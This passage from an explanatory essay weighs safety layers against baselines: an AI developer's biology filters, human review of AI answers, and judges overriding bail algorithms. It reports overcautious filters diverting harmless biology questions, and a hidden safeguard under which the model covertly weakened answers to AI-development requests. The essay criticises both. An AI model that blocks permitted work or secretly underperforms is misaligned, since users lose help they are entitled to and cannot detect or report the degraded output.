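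Those percentages can't be compared directly with Fable's 5%, because a session can contain many requests. A filter that fired independently on 0.38% of requests would interrupt about 3.7% of sessions with ten requests each. But the classifier blocked nearly all biology questions because Anthropic had set it to do so, and a more accurate classifier would have followed that rule more closely.

The term "false positive" can hide blocks on harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, describes false positives as uses that a classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, a block on a scientist developing a heart drug is not a false positive, because the rules cover drug development. But the scientist's request is harmless, so the block should count as a false alarm when assessing the filter's net effect. As of September 2026, Anthropic's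 help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, although Fable still diverts much professional biology.

### An 85% cut in fallbacks

Anthropic suspended access to Fable soon after the launch, and the model was back with new guardrails by 2 July, as Harvey (2026) described in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It*.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the new version triggered about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Fable could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and give doctors more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by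 then Claude Opus 5.

The effect across all users was probably modest, though the improvement could be large for people with health questions. If biology had caused every fallback at launch, and sessions with a fallback had fallen in the same proportion as fallbacks, the share of sessions affected would have dropped from just under 5% to about 0.75%. The true change would be smaller because the original 5% included fallbacks for cybersecurity and other subjects.

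A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show whether safety got worse. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests and the new one diverts 150 of them. The reduction is 85% whether all 850 newly allowed requests were harmless or 50 of them were dangerous. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, meaning research with both beneficial and harmful applications, but the announcement gives no detection rate before or after the change.

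In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the improvement differently. It says the new classifier fires 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, while research queries still go to an Opus model. If the 85% applies both to these elementary requests and to all biology fallbacks, and research queries fall back about as often as before, nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions. That would make the launch filter's false-alarm problem worse than the phrase "dual-use" suggests. Alternatively, the two statements may be loose descriptions of the same result.

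Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access to Mythos with looser biology filters. Anthropic had promised access for some biomedical researchers within weeks of the June launch, and by September it had enrolled the program's first participants in partnership with the US government. Only certain American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 then. In November, Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on the public model and invited organisations to apply to a "recently expanded" version of the program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

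The wording of a request is often not enough to judge it by, and vetting lets the company also consider who sent it. The remaining loss then falls on researchers outside the program, including any whose organisations are not yet eligible.

### Hold back, filter or release without a filter

Anthropic defended the broad filter by comparing it with holding Fable back for "weeks or months" while it improved the safeguards. Compared with a delay, users whose harmless biology questions go to Opus lose almost nothing, since Opus would have answered them anyway, and everyone else gets a better model.

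Critics have instead measured the loss against a Fable that would have answered. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-leader of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, who complained that Fable would not help people working on AI for cancer. He was reacting to Fable's limits on AI research, covered below, but the same comparison applies to biology. A cancer researcher whom the filter diverts to Opus is worse off only relative to getting an answer from Fable.

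A made-up example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose people send 1,000,000 harmless requests, of which 40,000 concern biology, and 10 dangerous biology requests. Each harmless request that Fable answers instead of Opus is worth one unit. Each dangerous request that Fable answers does an expected harm of *H* units. The broad filter diverts all the harmless biology requests and 9 of the dangerous ones. A narrower filter, which takes longer to build, diverts 6,000 harmless requests (85% fewer) and 8 dangerous ones. The total value of each policy is then:

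- hold back: 0
- no filter: 1,000,000 − 10*H*
- broad filter: 960,000 − *H*
- narrower filter: 994,000 − 2*H*

| *H* | Hold back | No filter | Broad filter | Narrower filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 999,000 | 959,900 | 993,800 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 900,000 | 950,000 | 974,000 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 860,000 | 794,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −9,000,000 | −40,000 | −1,006,000 |

A different policy is best in each row. The broad filter is better than no filter when *H* is above about 4,400, and better than holding back when *H* is below 960,000. The narrower filter is better than the broad one when *H* is below 34,000. *H* can be very large even if very few dangerous requests lead to catastrophe. For example, if one dangerous request in ten million causes a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is as bad as a trillion lost units, *H* is 100,000.

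Anthropic's comparison with holding Fable back can therefore justify releasing it with a filter, but not the filter's breadth. A filter that also diverted every question about history would still be better than holding Fable back, as long as most users gained. To defend the breadth, Anthropic has to show that a narrower filter would have allowed too much harm or was not yet available.

It makes the second argument, which the dates partly support. The narrower classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, so waiting for it would have taken weeks or months. But this argument stopped applying to everyday health questions in August. For the research requests that Fable still diverts, the relevant comparison is now with an even narrower filter or faster vetting.

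The right baseline also depends on whether Anthropic would have waited. The claim that it would have is credible, because in April 2026 it had limited an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. But Goldman notes that Fable launched just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial reason not to wait long. If it would have launched with weaker filters instead, the right baseline is a less filtered Fable.

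When Fable was suspended in June, everyone lost access to it, which briefly created the baseline in which the model is held back. Anthropic could have used that period to study what people do without the model. A few weeks would be far too short to show any effect on the risk of a biological attack, which would be hard to measure even over years.

### The missing evidence on harm

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes tests in which specialists tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with an unfiltered version of the model. The biologists among them gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Anthropic judges that its safeguards make the risk of catastrophe from known kinds of chemical and biological weapon "low, but still not negligible".

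Those are judgements about capability and remaining risk, not about how much harm the filter prevented. The filter reroutes requests to a fallback model, so the harm it prevents depends on how much more dangerous Fable's answer would be than the fallback model's.

Opus 5 scored only slightly below the Mythos models on one published test, a virology exam that includes images. Mythos 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, all far above the human experts' average of 0.221. If this exam measured danger well, sending a virology question from Fable to Opus 5 would achieve little. However, Anthropic says that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much, and its own filters may block the request a second time. The exam also tests knowledge, while the greater danger may come from help with long research projects. Still, the value of the broad filter depends on a difference between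 Fable and Opus 5 that this exam hardly shows.

The loss to users is easier to measure, but nobody appears to have measured it for biology research. Anthropic could give Fable and Mythos the same harmless research tasks and have scientists judge the results. Since both run on the same underlying model, any systematic difference would come from their safeguards. Counting fallbacks can't replace this test, because the loss from each fallback depends on the fallback model. That loss presumably shrank when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8, even for requests that the filter treated as before. The count also misses any biologist who gave up on Fable in June.

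### Hidden limits on AI-development requests

At launch Fable also had a safeguard that users could not see. When the safeguard detected requests related to advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it made Fable's help less effective. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

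In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target fewer requests, so Anthropic could launch quickly "with very few false positives".

This is a reasonable engineering argument. A user who sees each block can reword the request until it gets through, so the developer has to block many requests that merely resemble dangerous ones. If the user sees only a mediocre answer, they can't easily tell whether rewording helped. The hidden safeguard may well have affected fewer harmless requests than a visible one would, and when Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives.

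But each false alarm does more damage when it is hidden from the user. Users who see a fallback notice can rephrase the question, trust the answer less or try another service. If the model deliberately weakens its answer without telling them, they may build on that answer, or conclude that an approach doesn't work when the model could have made it work.

Hiding the intervention also prevents outsiders from measuring its effect. With the visible filters, evaluators could identify the tasks that Opus had answered and publish separate scores, although in Anthropic's coding tool they had to search the logs to find them. An answer weakened by the hidden filter looks like an ordinary failure, so evaluators can't separate the affected cases from the rest. They also have no unrestricted copy of the model to use as a control.

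Testing Fable on a broad sample of requests would not solve the problem. Even if the safeguard ruined every answer it affected, overall success would fall by at most 0.03 percentage points, far less than an agent's results ordinarily vary between benchmark runs. Evaluators could focus on AI-development tasks, where the effect would be larger, but a poor result might still mean only that Fable was bad at those tasks.

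Outsiders therefore could not check the claim of very few false positives, nor could the people affected help, because they did not know when to complain. Anthropic now asks users to report wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its filters, and users can report only the interventions they notice.

Under the revised policy, users see a notice when a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic's help page lists a narrow set of AI-development tasks that can trigger the fallback, including building large-scale training systems and designing AI chips. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Evaluators can at least count the visible fallbacks and compare the answers with those of other models.

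## People checking AI answers

Many organisations have a person check an AI's answer before anyone acts on it. The no-intervention baseline here is accepting every answer unreviewed. A reviewer causes a recovery by correcting a wrong answer and a disruption by overturning a right one. If the AI is right 75% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones three to one, so the reviewer raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers they correct is more than three times the share of right answers they overturn. If the AI is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times.

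### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two errors that result from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, for example when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

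The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 1988, when the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected that output.

Review makes AI answers less accurate only when the reviewer overturns correct ones. Automation bias gets more attention, but if a reviewer approves everything, the answers stay the same and the only loss is the reviewer's time. Automation bias does harm when the person would have done better without the AI, or when an organisation uses a system that it would not have dared to use without a reviewer.

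### Two studies of a model that was right 75% of the time

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could do better than deferring to an AI on two-choice questions in subjects they knew little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they answered on their own, questioned a chatbot, and then answered again, which took about seven minutes. The researchers had recorded the chatbot's answers in advance and chose the questions so that each person saw three it got right and one it got wrong.

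In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw a written answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes doing research on the web. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

| How people answered | Share right |
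|---|---|
| First study: alone | 55% |
| First study: after questioning the chatbot | 69% |
| First study: after questioning it and reading arguments for both answers | 73% |
| Second study: web research only | 73% |
| Second study: AI answer and web research | 74% |
| Second study: AI answer, web research and suggested points to check | 73% |
| Either study: accepting every AI answer | 75% |

No group scored higher than it would have by accepting every AI answer. In the first study, the two groups that used the chatbot averaged 71%, and a shortfall that large would rarely occur by chance (P = 0.007).

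In the published counts, the chatbot's recorded answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants got 72 of those right. It was right in the other 576, and by subtraction participants got about 100 of those wrong. They therefore corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers and overturned about 18% of the right ones. Because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones, participants could beat the chatbot only if their correction rate was more than three times their overturn rate, and it was roughly twice as high.

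Not all of the 72 recoveries came from good questioning. In 20 of them, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation although its recorded answer was wrong. In 40, the participant noticed a contradiction in what the chatbot said or pieced together useful information. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose errors are consistent. The chatbot's inconsistency also makes the 75% baseline less certain. In some of the 100 lost cases, it may have argued for the wrong answer in conversation, so someone who deferred to it then would also have been wrong.

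The second study used fixed answers, so it doesn't have that problem. Its participants spent roughly 1,700 hours checking answers, and their accuracy was a point or two lower than if they had accepted every answer. After researching a question, they were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

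The ten people without an AI answer were too few for a firm comparison of averages, but their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who saw one. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answer, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer seems to have moved people's scores towards the AI's own score of 75%, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

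Both models date from 2023. A current model would probably get more of these questions right, so people would find it harder to do better than simply accepting its answers. The studies don't show how people would handle a current model's more persuasive mistakes.

### Earlier, more optimistic data

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues reported an experiment in which people who consulted a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

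Participants may have answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can beat the model without any skill at judging its arguments, but it stops working once the model knows everything the reviewer does. The reanalysis is only suggestive, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. Conversation length also made no difference on the reading-comprehension questions, so the gains there need another explanation.

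### Results across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

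| Person and AI together, compared with | All results | AI better alone | Person better alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| The AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |

The best-known figure, −0.23 in the first row (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), compares the person and AI working together against whichever of the two did better alone in each experiment. Where the person did better, the comparison shows the effect of adding an AI, not of adding a reviewer. The figure therefore does not show that human review is worse than no review.

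The bottom row compares people and AI together with the AI alone, which is the right baseline. On average, the combination did somewhat better, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. That average combines two opposite effects. In about two-thirds of the results, the AI was better alone, and adding a person lowered performance by 0.53. In the rest, adding a person raised it by 2.20.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which having people check an AI's answers lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. Both tasks used the same interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points lower than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points higher than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues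 suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it.

The overall loss came from the older experiments. Compared with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, the effect was −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021, but there was no clear effect in 2022 (0.01) or 2023 (0.11). The tasks and kinds of AI also differed between years, so this is weak evidence that reviewers were improving.

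*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same loss in experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. From 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, it estimated an effect of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) against the better party. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the estimate may contain errors they missed. As models improve, the AI will more often be the better party, so a loss of this kind will more often mean that oversight left outcomes worse than no oversight.

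Average scores usually weight all mistakes equally. A pharmacist who needlessly queries 100 correct prescriptions but stops one fatal dose lowers the accuracy rate, yet does more good than harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very serious errors in their 2024 review.

### Radiologists and fact-checkers

Even careful, skilled reviewers can lose accuracy. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Alex Moehring describes an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimates. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not change their average accuracy, so the AI's unreviewed estimates were probably more accurate than most radiologists' assisted ones.

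The average again combined two opposite effects. The radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it when it was confident, especially that a patient did not have a condition, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

Moehring describes two mistakes behind this. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. A made-up example shows the effect of the second mistake. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 30%. If both are responding to the same shadow, the right estimate is still 30%. A radiologist who treats the two opinions as independent multiplies the evidence:

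odds = (0.3 ÷ 0.7)² ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.9) = 1.65, or a probability of 62%

The radiologist now thinks the patient probably has the condition, although neither opinion alone supports that.

Moehring's team also gave fact-checkers an AI's estimate of whether each statement was true. When the AI's confidence was very high, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI alone would have. Some overrode it even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true. If such an estimate is accurate, overriding it indiscriminately makes 19 right answers wrong for each wrong one it corrects. The researchers attribute most of this to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information. Both experiments used AI classifiers, so chatbots, whose answers come with arguments, may affect people differently.

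### Why no simple rule is safe

Human review can reduce accuracy even when reviewers know exactly how reliable their own judgments are. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an AI who each estimate the probability that the answer to a question is yes. Both are calibrated, so when either says 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. A fixed rule turns each pair of estimates into a yes or a no. They prove that unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it will be less accurate in some situations than the worse of the two.

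The following example uses the rule "follow whoever is more confident" and is built with the method in their proof. The last three columns show the number of right answers.

| Cases | Person's estimate | AI's estimate | Truth | Person alone | AI alone | More confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 80% | No | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Yes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
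| 3 | 80% | 40% | No | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Yes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 34 | | | | 29 | 29 | 28 |

Each party's estimates are calibrated. For instance, the person says 80% in 15 cases, and the answer is yes in 12 of them. But whenever one party says 80% and the other says 40%, the answer is no, so the more confident party is wrong. The rule of following the more confident party therefore does worse than either party alone.

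Someone with records of both parties' past estimates and the true answers could notice the pattern, answer no in those six cases, and get all 34 right. Peng and colleagues conclude that successful collaboration needs either such records or judgements that are independent of each other. Independence is hard to arrange when both parties look at the same X-ray.

The theorem allows one exception, a rule that follows one party by default and lets the second override the first only when the second is certain. If the certainty is justified, the override is always right. This supports giving reviewers the narrow job of catching obvious errors, but the fact-checkers' overconfidence suggests that people feel certain more often than they should.

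The theorem proves that bad situations exist for every such rule, but it does not show how common they are. It applies to yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy, and real reviewers do not follow a fixed rule.

### Attempts to make reviewers better

One common suggestion is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think first, and found that such designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies also answered first, but did no better than if they had simply accepted the AI's answers, so answering first is not enough by itself. Those studies cannot show whether it helped, because every participant did it.

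Reading arguments for both answers looked more promising in Recchia and colleagues' first study. People who did this were more accurate than the other participants when the chatbot was wrong, and not detectably less accurate when it was right. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the overall difference between the groups could be due to chance. The people who read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities for their answers. Offering some participants a £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

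The list of points to check did not help either, and may have done harm. Among the first 67 freelancers, those who received it scored 72%, compared with 74% for the rest. The difference disappeared among the next 39, who earned $15 for each right answer and worked under slightly different instructions. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points would point a non-expert in a useful direction.

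The evidence on training is indirect. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the other participants did so in 9.0%, counting trials where the advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

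Nobody assigned the training at random, so it may not explain the gap between the cadets and the public. The cadets did better in practice rounds (77% correct, against 52% for the public), although adjusting for this did not remove the gap. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

The study reports that the cadets rejected correct advice 44.4% of the time and the public 45.1%. Those rates are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If so, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected the AI. The analysis includes 1,592 trials for the public, which is about as many as all the public's easier rounds with AI advice.

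Feedback may matter more than general instruction. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, the effect size for people and AI together, compared with the better of the two working alone, was −0.31. When people saw both, it was +0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the papers had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the experiments could explain the pattern.

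Dividing the work between people and AI avoids some of these problems. In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. The model classified the images on which its predicted confidence was higher than the person's and passed on the rest. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. This approach uses the joint data that the theorem requires. The two meta-analyses also found better outcomes where people and AI divided the work, but only four results in the 2024 one were of this kind.

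### The legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

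These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite fault, rejecting correct output, which is how a reviewer makes decisions less accurate than the system's own. It also doesn't explicitly require anyone to compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. Knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. Recchia and colleagues' participants knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, but doing their own research still made them more confident in its mistakes.

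There are reasons besides accuracy to require human review. A reviewer can notice that someone is using the system for a purpose it was not built for, or hear an applicant's objection. Experiments with fixed questions don't measure either ability. If the reviewer can reverse a decision, the people affected also have someone to hold responsible.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them, including when officials override a risk score. He also argued that the policies help governments justify adopting faulty systems, because having a reviewer creates a false sense of security and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

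The experiments support his first argument for tasks where the AI outperforms the reviewer, but support it much less where the reviewer knows something the AI does not. His second argument is harder to test because it depends on whether an agency would have rejected the system without being able to promise a human reviewer. If so, the right baseline is the agency's old procedure, and even a reviewer who approves everything can leave people worse off.

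Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it. However, a small trial could not settle whether the oversight helps if the reviewer's main value lies in stopping rare disasters.

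## Judges overriding risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. The judge can follow the algorithm's recommendation or override it. The experiments on human reviewers used questions with known answers, so researchers could count every mistake. They can't do that for bail decisions, because the court later learns what released defendants did, but nobody learns what detained defendants would have done.

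Here the judge is the safety layer, and the baseline is what would happen if the algorithm were followed every time. Two studies estimated this baseline in different ways, and their results appear to conflict.

### The selective labels problem

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes ("labels") are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that it also arises outside criminal justice, wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. The same problem affects evaluations of AI filters that block requests.

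Suppose a judge detains 200 of 1,000 defendants and releases the other 800, of whom 80 (10%) commit a new crime. The table gives three possibilities for the 200 detained, all of which produce identical court records.

| Detained people who would have offended | Crime rate if everyone were released | Judge's accuracy, counting every detention as correct | Judge's true accuracy | Accuracy of releasing everyone |
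|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 of 200 | 24% | 92% | 88% | 76% |
| 80 of 200 | 16% | 92% | 80% | 84% |
| 10 of 200 | 9% | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Counting every detention as correct makes 92% of the judge's decisions correct in all three rows, but the judge does better than releasing everyone only in the first. A developer who counts every blocked request as a prevented harm makes the same mistake. Leaving out the detained defendants also hides the differences between the rows, because the crime rate among released defendants is 10% in all three.

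A model trained on such records has the same problem, because it learns only about the kinds of people whose outcomes the human decisions revealed (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018). Statistical adjustment can correct for this if the records contain everything that influenced the judge. If the judge also saw something the records lack, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers. That range can be too wide to use. In the first of the two court studies, filling in the missing outcomes with the best and worst cases implied that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

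### Lenient and strict judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang narrowed that range by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. They studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of what the judges had seen.

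Judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned a judge almost at random. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants, while others released more than 95%. Because their defendants were similar on average, researchers can use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate how some of the people detained by strict judges would have behaved.

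In the example above, the first judge released 80% of defendants, and 10% of those released committed a crime. Suppose a second judge with similar defendants releases 90%, and 13% of those released commit a crime. A straight line through these two points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which matches the middle row of the table. So about 80 of the first judge's 200 detained defendants would have offended if released.

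Angelova and colleagues fitted such lines to all 62 judges. They repeated this for defendants who scored below each of a series of risk cutoffs, which gave the misconduct rate if the algorithm released only those defendants. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates judgement from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks defendants in the same order of risk, will perform exactly as well as the algorithm. With the release rate fixed, every case of misconduct avoided also means one fewer person detained needlessly.

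### Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 100%. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. A more sophisticated algorithm would have done better than 95% of them. The journal version, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also reports the 90% figure.

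The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released people at random. That figure is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how much misconduct detention prevented. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, or about 132 people per 1,000 defendants. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct, or 147 per 1,000. Detaining 170 people per 1,000 therefore prevented about 15 cases, though the uncertainty in the 14.7% alone allows anything from none to about 35. Angelova and colleagues write that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate. That is true of the rate among released defendants, but the total number of cases would probably rise.

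These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 16% of those released. Another way of fitting the line puts the rate for everyone at 13.5%, which implies about 2% for the detained. That is hard to believe, because the detained generally had longer criminal records. The estimates may therefore be somewhat too low, which would make the algorithm look better than it is. But they would have to be too low by about 2.4 points to remove the judges' average disadvantage.

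### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't fully explain the differences between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too.

The researchers could not reliably identify individual good judges, so they compared two groups. They called a judge "low-skill" if the probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and "high-skill" otherwise, so even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would count as high-skill. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it.

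The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the information in the risk score in much the same way. They differed in how they used everything else:

- Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which did predict it.
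- Low-skill judges required money for release more often, by 9.9 percentage points. High-skill judges more often imposed supervision or drug and alcohol conditions.
- After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, low-skill judges released 5.6 points fewer people over the next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed.

The last contrast is weaker than it looks, because the gap between the groups is less than twice its standard error. The judges' backgrounds explained little. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but that was the only clear result among eight characteristics, and one such result could easily arise by chance.

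The difference in release conditions also makes the word "skill" questionable. If drug treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being better at predicting who is dangerous. Such a judge still improves outcomes, but a better algorithm for deciding whom to release would not reproduce the benefit.

### When the method fails

The comparison depends on random assignment of defendants to judges. If lenient judges tended to get safer defendants, their records would understate the danger of releasing the people whom strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues accounted for shifts and found that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges, which makes this bias unlikely.

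The method also assumes that the line continues to a release rate of 100%. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no records of how those people behave when released, and the true rate could rise sharply at the end of the line. The researchers tested this by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assuming the worst or best about everyone beyond that point. They still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

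A company could use the same method on human moderators who receive flagged requests at random and differ in strictness. A single software filter doesn't provide this variation, so its developer would have to create it, for example by letting some flagged cases through at random.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether judges saw the Public Safety Assessment's risk score. The tool recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, with no deposit. Judges saw the recommendation in 948 of the 1,891 first arrests in the data and decided without it in the other 943.

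The researchers count two kinds of error. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and a missed risk is release on a signature for someone who is then arrested again. Court records show missed risks but not unnecessary bail. Because the trial is randomised, though, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature should be the same in both groups. If judges who see the score correctly release 2% more of all arrestees, they must impose unnecessary bail on 2% fewer. The trial can therefore estimate the difference in errors between the groups, but not the total for either.

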